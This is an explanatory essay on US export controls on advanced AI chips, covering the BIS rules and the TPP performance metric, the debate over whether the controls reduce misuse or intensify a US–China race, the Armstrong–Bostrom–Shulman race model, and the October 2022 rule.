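# US Export Controls on AI Chips: Misuse Prevention and the Risk of a Faster Race

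## What US chip controls restrict

United States export controls on AI chips limit which foreign buyers may obtain the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules on October 7, 2022, mainly targeting China. Since then, under two presidents, BIS has tightened the limits, loosened them and tightened them again. The rules apply to AI chips (data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100), computers that contain them, and much of the equipment used to make the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls on the grounds that China wants the chips to build AI models that would help it surpass the American military, and that such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction,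 other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

### Compute and the companies behind it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, using an enormous number of examples. Running the trained model, called inference, uses those weights to turn a user's input into an answer. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw video games, became the standard hardware for both because they can do many of these multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Demand for GPUs has grown very fast. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months,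 growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

When BIS wrote its first rules, training was the main concern, and inference seemed to need relatively little compute. Inference has since become more important. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and more compute at that stage improves their answers. Developers also run existing models to produce training data for new ones, and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, emphasizes this shift. The technical point doesn't depend on the institute's politics. A country with plenty of inference chips and few training chips is better placed today than it would have been in 2022.

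Chips are also easier to regulate than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy. A large training run needs a building full of hardware and draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to ship the hardware, and engineers can count the operations it performs. Ansari gives these as the standard reasons for governing AI through compute, but adds that the controls assume somebody can tell where a chip goes after the sale and what its owner does with it, and don't themselves provide a way to find out.

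Very few companies can produce such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used ones but owns no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, using processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American companies are involved at nearly every stage, since chip designers worldwide use software from Cadence and Synopsys, and chip factories use machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research.

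### Reaching sales that never touch American soil

This last fact gives Washington power over foreign firms. An Nvidia chip can leave a TSMC factory in Taiwan, go into a server in a third country and end up in Shenzhen without ever entering the United States. Ordinary export law, which covers goods leaving the country, would be hard to apply to that sale, and harder still if a Chinese company had designed the chip.

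The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. An item made abroad falls under US export rules if the item, the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The version of the rule for advanced computing adds conditions on the chip's performance and destination. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, a fast enough chip bound for China will nearly always meet the test, whoever designed or sells it. In 2023 BIS extended this version of the rule from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries.

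A foreign manufacturer could ignore these controls, but it would risk heavy fines and the loss of the American tools and software it needs to operate. According to the Institute for Progress, TSMC faced a $1 billion penalty over chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) that went to the Chinese company Huawei. The US has also relied on allies to restrict some equipment. The Dutch government has used its own licensing to keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China.

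### How BIS handles a sale

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted rules under the act from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so BIS can change policy overnight, and it has several times changed policy almost that quickly.

US chip controls start with the Commerce Control List, a catalog of goods, software and technology in which each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Each entry lists the capabilities that bring an item under it and the destinations for which an exporter must get a license before shipping.

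BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group A countries are partners of one kind or another. Group D countries raise particular concerns, such as national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4), or are under a US arms embargo (D:5). China is in D:5, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not, so the rules name it separately. Since the 2023 revision, the license requirement for AI chips has covered all countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those that also belong to partner groups A:5 or A:6. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4 and are not exempt, so a US policy about China also applies to data centers in the Gulf. BIS went further for the fastest chips in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which it abandoned that May; a correction in the Federal Register (2025) describes the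 requirement at that point as worldwide.

A license requirement lets an exporter ship only with BIS's approval, and BIS announces in advance how it is inclined to decide. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a license unless reviewers find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses this, so the exporter can expect a refusal unless there is a reason to approve. In case-by-case review, BIS states no presumption and decides on the facts of the application. In 2023, BIS set a presumption of approval for most buyers in D:1 and D:4 and a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau. Much of the later dispute has been about moving a chip from one of these policies to another while keeping the license requirement.

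In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau, subject to several conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. The new policy covers only exports from the United States. License applications to ship the same chips to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

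BIS considers where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, as well as where the chips will be delivered. If ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, ordered H100s for a data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial would apply just as it would for one in Beijing.

Some controls apply to named buyers. Exporters need a license to send specified items to the companies, institutes and individuals on the Entity List, and for many of those listed, the requirement covers every item under US export rules, however ordinary. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The list works only if the seller knows who is really buying. According to the Institute for Progress, for example, Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC by ordering through shell companies.

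BIS can also require a license because of how a buyer plans to use a chip. A chip too slow for entry 3A090 may still need a license if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer, which the regulations define by the performance of the whole installation. And BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular kind of sale requires a license. The letter takes effect at once and needs no new rule.

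### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips belong in 3A090, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers already count this way in their data sheets, so multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives the same result.

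Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If the rule used speed alone, a manufacturer could change a chip's reported performance by a factor of two by choosing which figure to report. Multiplying by the bit length mostly prevents this, since both figures give the H100 a TPP of about 15,830. If the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. For a chip with several processing units, TPP is the sum over all of them.

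Structured sparsity lets recent Nvidia chips skip some of the work when at least two of every four numbers in a table are zero. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, assumes this feature, but BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use it. The company's H100 data sheet gives the dense rate as half the headline figure, or 1,979 trillion. Using the headline figure in the formula would give a TPP of 31,664, double the legal value.

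Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for the H200 as for the H100. The table's figures for the B200, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, are Nvidia's figures for the eight-chip DGX B200 system divided by eight. The H20 is a slower variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and kept just under the 2023 limits. Its figures come from a trade press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300, the fastest Nvidia chip on the American market, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Those ratios imply that the H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. The table's figures give the same result, so the H20 figures look right.

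| Chip | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H20's TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, is higher. Bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed for running models.

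A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the model's weights for each token. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read that much, so it can't produce more than about 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and could reach 57 tokens per second. That makes the H20 19 percent faster, close to the 20 percent advantage over the H100 that the Institute for Progress reports for inference.

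The comparison somewhat overstates the H20's performance. A data center usually handles many users' requests together, reading the weights once for all of them, and as the batch grows, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The 20 percent figure best describes work limited by memory speed. The H20 is slow at training, where the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory and higher memory bandwidth, and Nvidia advertises up to twice the inference speed. Bandwidth accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Much of the rest probably comes from memory size (141 gigabytes against 80), since in one of Nvidia's own comparisons the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 only 8. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center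 chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

For years the performance limits in 3A090 ignored memory bandwidth, so a chip like the H20 could stay within them. BIS added bandwidth to the licensing test for China in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both requirements, while the B200 meets neither.

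People who accept the figures above still disagree about whether the controls make the world safer. Supporters say that withholding compute keeps dangerous capabilities from rivals and from people who would misuse them, and allows more time for safety work. Critics say the controls intensify the race between the United States and China, concentrate computing power in a few countries and make cooperation on safety less likely.

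## The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for restricting chips rests on five claims. The first is that advanced AI takes a great deal of compute, and the second is that the United States and its allies control the supply of chips. The third is that a country cut off from that supply can't make up the loss by smuggling chips, renting them, building its own or getting by with fewer. The fourth is that the resulting delay affects dangerous uses of AI, and the fifth is that the leading country uses some of the time it gains to work on safety. Someone who supports the controls for the sake of AI safety needs all five claims to be true, while someone who cares only about military advantage doesn't need the fifth.

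Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. Cheap and capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had led some people to dismiss the controls, but Amodei argued that they mattered more than before. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI, and China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses of it. If China didn't obtain them, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and might make their lead permanent because AI systems can help build better AI systems. He still held this view a year later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes him comparing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

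### Whether a limit on chips holds

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's abilities as developers spend more on training it. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given score, which he guesses falls about fourfold a year. Developers spend the savings on stronger models, so total spending still rises. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

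Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on the same trend. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another factor of 10,000 is possible by 2030. That would take tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power. He says his argument would fail if scaling laws stopped working, algorithms became much better, or developers could spread one training run across many sites.

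Falling training costs help anyone who wants one particular capability, but they don't help a country catch up to the frontier, because its rivals' costs fall too. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.6 million in three years. If a limit leaves a country with a tenth of the compute it wants, costs will fall enough to make up the difference in about 20 months. A limit can therefore keep a rival behind the leader for as long as it stays in force, but it can only delay any specific danger.

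Control of supply is the strongest part of the case. Belfield points out that every item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Its weakness is political. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who opposes the controls, notes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that Washington brought Japan and the Netherlands in against their will and both still resist parts of the policy.

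Amodei concedes that some chips will get through. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some bought legally and some probably smuggled, and he doesn't think the controls were designed to prevent purchases on that scale. He argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, he was less worried about rented chips because the United States can cut off access at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Ansari adds that developers can also get around the controls by combining many slower chips.

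Amodei and Triolo disagree more about the timing of China's progress in chipmaking than about the facts. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which is too late to matter if the decisive period ends by 2030. Triolo cites supporters of the controls who now admit that they may need a decade to give American developers a clear advantage, by which time China's chip industry will have advanced considerably.

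Efficiency is the hardest way around the controls to block. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers responding to higher costs with leaner models and better software. But American developers can copy whatever Chinese developers publish and run it on more chips. Efficiency therefore makes up for China's chip disadvantage only if American developers fail to copy it, or if China just needs models that are good enough for its purposes.

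### Which misusers the limit reaches

A chip limit most constrains people who need very many chips at once. Some of the people governments worry about need that many, but others need almost none.

An army that wants AI for one weapon, such as a drone's guidance system, can manage with a few thousand chips, and a large state will find them. Limits on chips matter more if the army depends on its country's best general-purpose models or has to run them for a whole command structure. Amodei has this broader military use in mind. Triolo replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That may be true, but an army can adopt a civilian model after it is built. Triolo is more convincing about rented chips. A military contractor is unlikely to put sensitive data on a foreign company's servers, so limits on overseas data centers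 probably do little against military use in particular.

Security services mostly need chips for inference, such as reading messages or matching faces. This takes an adequate model and a lot of hardware running for years, but much of that hardware can be older, slower or Chinese. Export controls make surveillance more expensive and may lower its quality, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

State hackers need a very good model and enough compute to run many copies. They can steal a model's weights, or sign up under a false name with the company that offers it. In 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because Mythos improves hacking. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* calls the ban irrelevant and the added risk overstated. The ban applied to models, and chip controls would not have restricted foreign customers' use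 of an American model.

Chip controls affect terrorists the least, because terrorists don't train frontier models and a small group can run an open-weight model on a few machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that the controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. But if a laboratory subject to the controls publishes the strongest open-weight models, slowing it also delays everyone's access to the capability. Defenders could use that time to patch software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they would have to do the work before the delay ends.

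Triolo considers the move from terrorists to China the original mistake. He says people working on AI safety around 2021 and 2022 wanted to prevent misuse in general, and only later settled on one country as the target. The analysis above partly supports him. Chip limits work poorly against the non-state groups that first caused the worry, though they work better against a state, which could do harm on a larger scale.

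### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

Controls might also reduce the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This depends on how the leading country uses its lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe, but that if the two sides were level, neither could pause without falling behind. He granted that opponents of American safety laws had a point when they warned that China would jump ahead. He prefers export controls because they lengthen the lead by holding the rival back, without the country having to speed up its own work and leave less time for care.

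Triolo sees Amodei's support for controls as a reversal, and quotes his 2017 warning that a US–China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Amodei says that fear of a race and support for controls "aren't really opposed", and the two are logically compatible. A lead over China would give American companies room to pause, but it doesn't make a pause likely. Those companies also race each other, and a firm with a rival a few weeks behind it in San Francisco gains nothing from a two-year national lead. Amodei answers that one law can bind every Western company. The claim that the leader will use its lead for safety therefore depends largely on whether the US passes such a law.

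Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt the forecast. They discuss a similar plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work. They object that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment, and that the plan requires China to wait quietly while the United States builds a decisive technology. The objection about priorities is more immediate, although a government's priorities can change faster than a chip industry can.

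The lead may also be too short to allow for a pause. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI advantages last months, citing a popular ranking on which the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent in about a year. That margin doesn't convert neatly into time, but Amodei himself judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. A six-month pause would have used up most of that lead.

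### The case against

Critics of the controls also reason in steps. They say China sees the controls as hostile and builds its own chip supply, while American companies and politicians cite the rivalry as a reason to hurry. They add that the two countries lose the trade and goodwill that gave each a stake in the other's stability, and that the world's compute becomes concentrated in a few states and firms that nobody can check. These claims support each other, but each describes a separate harm, so refuting one doesn't refute the rest.

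After Washington eased the limits on the H200, alesziegler defended the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many of whose users work on AI risk. alesziegler argued that if superintelligence may be near, the world needs an international pause, which requires trust, and hostile measures in AI destroy that trust. alesziegler also argued that if superintelligence is far off, the controls weaken every country's incentive to avoid becoming an outcast, because they impose on China the sort of trade restriction usually kept for outcast states such as Russia.

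The argument about outcast states is the weaker of the two, and alesziegler admitted to little confidence in it. It works only if AI chips are more like steel or oil than like fighter jets or rocket parts, which governments routinely refuse to sell even to countries with which they have normal relations. The argument in a later post by the same writer is stronger. China's official history describes a century of humiliation, from the First Opium War to 1949, in which technologically stronger powers exploited the country. A government that teaches this history is unlikely to accept second place in AI.

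The controls didn't necessarily cause China's drive for self-sufficiency. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies in October 2018, four years before the first chip rule. The controls changed the market more than China's ambition, because Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia now had to care whether Huawei succeeded. Rendall and colleagues think China still isn't clearly racing toward superintelligence but may feel forced to if Americans keep insisting that a race is on.

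Abiri writes mainly about rivalry as an excuse. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety rule. That is true only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. His examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating faster and not by adopting "European-style regulations", and OpenAI, which told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security. He finds a narrower version in Beijing, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the content rules.

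Chip controls can't have started this habit. Abiri himself cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. His argument also doesn't rule out the controls, since Congress could restrict chip exports and regulate strictly at home, which is roughly what Amodei wants. But his evidence weakens the forecast that a comfortable lead will calm Washington. By his figures, the United States already has about ten times China's AI computing capacity, yet its politicians still say there is no time for rules.

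People who worry about AI risk disagree over whether supporting the controls amounts to joining the race. Larks (2024), in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported on the Forum that a congressional commission wanted a government-backed program to build AI at least as smart as humans. One commenter replied that an arms race was about the least safe approach. Critics think the controls were already a step toward a race, since they make little sense unless one expects a race. Defenders say that racing means building quickly, and that refusing to sell chips is a different act.

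Triolo gives the most weight to lost cooperation. He argues that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy has blocked progress toward one. US blacklists make it harder for leading Chinese AI organizations even to attend international conferences. He also fears that if Beijing believed American firms were close to a decisive breakthrough using Taiwanese-made chips, it might take action over Taiwan that it otherwise wouldn't consider. Trade used to restrain both sides, because a war over the island would have cut off China's supply of the best chips along with everyone else's. The controls already deny China some of those chips, so it has less to lose. Rendall and colleagues share the concern but list reasons for doubt: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear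 weapons.

Supporters answer that the US can restrict chips and cooperate with China on safety at the same time. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans damage safety work with China by calling the controls AI safety. It recommends that separate organizations handle the controls and the cooperation, so that Chinese researchers can deal with people who have no role in the chip rules. It also suggests a compromise in which the US would stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to rented ones, with some monitoring for dangerous work. American authorities would be able to cut off that access. The essay concedes that Beijing would probably find this condescending.

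The same essay openly discusses the concentration of control over AI. People can agree that the world is safer when fewer actors control powerful AI and still disagree about who those actors should be. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home as well as it serves the country abroad, and Triolo expects secretive development that shuts out even allies. Even without export rules, cost would produce much of this concentration. The training run Belfield projects for 2030 needs hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which excludes nearly every company. He welcomes the small number of firms because inspectors can watch five or ten. Export controls mainly determine which countries those firms are in. Triolo proposes that the whole industry publish its model weights, which would break up the concentration but also make the models available to every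 terrorist group, and chip limits couldn't prevent that.

### Leverage for a later agreement

Defenders of the controls answer the charge of wasted goodwill by arguing that a government signs an arms agreement when it expects to do worse without one. They say China would have less reason to accept limits later if the United States had already given it equal access to chips. They add that the diplomatic damage dates from 2022 and that easing the rules now won't undo it.

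Belfield proposes one form the bargain could take. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear power plants, would check how each country regulates its most advanced AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import the best chips. He would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity, then add audits and security features on the chips themselves, and only then tie access to the agency's findings. China could gain access by passing the agency's checks, an incentive it wouldn't have under a rule that restricts Chinese buyers however carefully China regulates AI.

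Alesziegler thinks a larger American lead makes an equal deal less likely, because Washington would have to give up more to sign it, and suggests this may be why Cold War nuclear treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. If so, controls that slow China also make the United States less willing to bargain, and controls that fail leave it little to bargain with. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the view that the controls will fail, because limits on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, likewise argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI this way.

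The US also can't use export controls as leverage for a safety agreement if it trades them away for something else. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that governments now bargain over export controls in trade deals, at some risk to the controls' credibility. If Beijing can get chips by making a concession on trade, it doesn't need to offer one on AI safety. The bargaining theory is sound, but it requires an American government that wants a safety agreement and says what China would have to do to get the chips. The Biden administration didn't present its controls that way.

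### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written long before any chip rule, presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

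A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader picks safety level *s*. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay so long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

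*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader takes all the safety this allows. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity.

Chip controls can change both the lead and enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40 percent chance of disaster. If controls increase the lead alone, to 0.4, the chance falls to 20 percent. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, it rises to 50 percent, higher than before the controls. As long as the leader falls short of complete safety, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity.

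This reveals a tension between two of Amodei's statements. He defended a lead to ChinaTalk partly because it would give time for safety, but his essay says it could also give the United States and its allies a commanding and long-lasting position. He adds that his goal is to prevent military dominance by authoritarian states, and that China should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine. A Chinese official may not find that reassuring. As the winner's expected gain over the loser grows, *e* rises, and the same level of safety requires a longer lead.

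More competitors generally raise the chance of disaster. With *μ* and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities public, the average chance is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to 42 percent. A control that removes one competitor therefore lowers the risk, while one that prompts several countries to start their own programs raises it. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and if capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a weak one less likely to win.

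Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. In the same example, the two-team risk is 50 percent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67 percent when both capabilities are public, because a leader who can see a close rival has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Counting a rival's chips could have the same effect, although inspectors would need those counts to verify any treaty. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

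The model leaves out the response that critics of the controls fear most, because each team gets its capability by luck and can't invest to improve it. It also assumes one race, one winner and the same enmity between every pair of teams. It shows how a lead and hostility have opposing effects, but it can't be used to measure how much either has changed since 2022.

### Twelve months ahead or three

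The following example uses invented figures and includes the rival's response. Suppose that the safety work takes the leading country six months, during which its AI makes no other progress. Controls delay the rival, which responds by speeding up with more public money, domestic chips or longer hours. The new lead is the old lead plus the delay, minus the months that the rival recovers.

| Lead before controls (months) | Delay from controls | Months the rival recovers | New lead | Do six months of safety work fit? |
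|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes, with 6 to spare |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Yes, with 8 to spare |
| 12 | 6 | 13 | 5 | No, 1 short |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No, 3 short |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | Yes, with 3 to spare |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | No, 1 short |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 | No, 5 short |

A leader 12 months ahead can finish the work without any controls. Controls give that leader extra protection but lose it some goodwill, and they are a mistake only if the rival reacts very strongly. For a leader three months ahead, controls can determine whether it finishes, but the six-month delay is enough only if the rival recovers three months or less. If the rival recovers six months, the controls have achieved nothing, and if it recovers more, the leader would have been better off without them.

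If the rival had planned six months of safety work, it can easily recover six months by dropping that work. The lead is then back at three months, and the rival's AI is more dangerous than it would have been. The controls are therefore far more useful to the leader if the rival keeps up its safety work.

The table also assumes that the leader will spend as much of its lead on safety work as the work requires. In Amodei's illustration the leader spends a quarter of its lead, so a 12-month lead allows three months of safety work, and the full six months would require a two-year lead. A law requiring developers to do the work could achieve more than another six months of delay.

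Safety research can also help without a lead. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues propose that whoever solves an alignment problem should give the solution away. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

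## The first controls, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, by letter that they now needed licenses to sell their fastest AI chips to China. The news came out on September 1, and critics soon objected that a ban on Nvidia's best products would give Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked. Those designers couldn't win customers from Nvidia because their chips were worse, and they couldn't improve their chips without customers. Gregory Allen, who ran the AI governance project at CSIS, accepted this reasoning in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. He thought a ban on chip sales alone would have made no sense, but he supported the policy because the rule that BIS issued on October 7 also restricted the software, machines and parts that China would need to make its own chips.

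### The rule of October 7, 2022

Under the new rule, a chip needed a license for China if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions. Allen explains that the link-speed condition targeted chips meant for networking in data centers and left China free to buy fast processors for products such as game consoles. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

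BIS reviewed license applications for these chips with a presumption of denial, so Allen called the license requirement a ban in practice. It applied to every buyer in China, even an American company with a data center there. He defended its breadth by pointing to a narrower restriction that had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which shell companies bought for it. Allen concluded that the United States couldn't keep chips from China's military while selling them to Chinese companies. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* adds that the Chinese government and military had for years openly asked for American chips in procurement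 records, to run surveillance systems and military supercomputers.

BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including that university and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. It extended the foreign direct product rule so that chip factories outside China would need a license to supply these organizations. The separate controls on chips for Chinese supercomputers applied to any system with at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) of 64-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet.

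The manufacturing limits covered older technology than the chip limits. They applied to any Chinese factory that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometers or better, or storage chips with 128 or more layers. Sellers needed a license to send such a factory any item covered by US export rules, even an ordinary spare part. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had begun mass production at 14 nanometers only that year, eight years after Intel. The rule cut off even older equipment for that plant, so Allen believed Washington wanted to put the production line out of business. License applications faced a presumption of denial, but BIS would judge them case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States and partner countries. Allen expected this exception to help win over South Korea, whose companies had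 invested heavily in Chinese plants.

The rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before shipping, helping to ship or servicing equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even equipment that US export rules didn't otherwise cover. This mattered because the most complex machines need regular visits from the maker's engineers. Congress had authorized BIS to control Americans' support for foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and BIS had generally applied that power only to people who knew they were contributing to such a program. It now declared that helping to make advanced chips could count as support for weapons of mass destruction even when nobody could determine the chips' final use. BIS justified this by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies and the armed forces share technology.

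### The reasons BIS gave

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, it cited concerns about military power, weapons of mass destruction and repression. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, plan operations and run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also wrote that supercomputers were improving the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that AI surveillance tools were tracking citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS didn't mention AI accidents or models that act against their developers' intentions, and it didn't discuss terrorists or criminals using AI.

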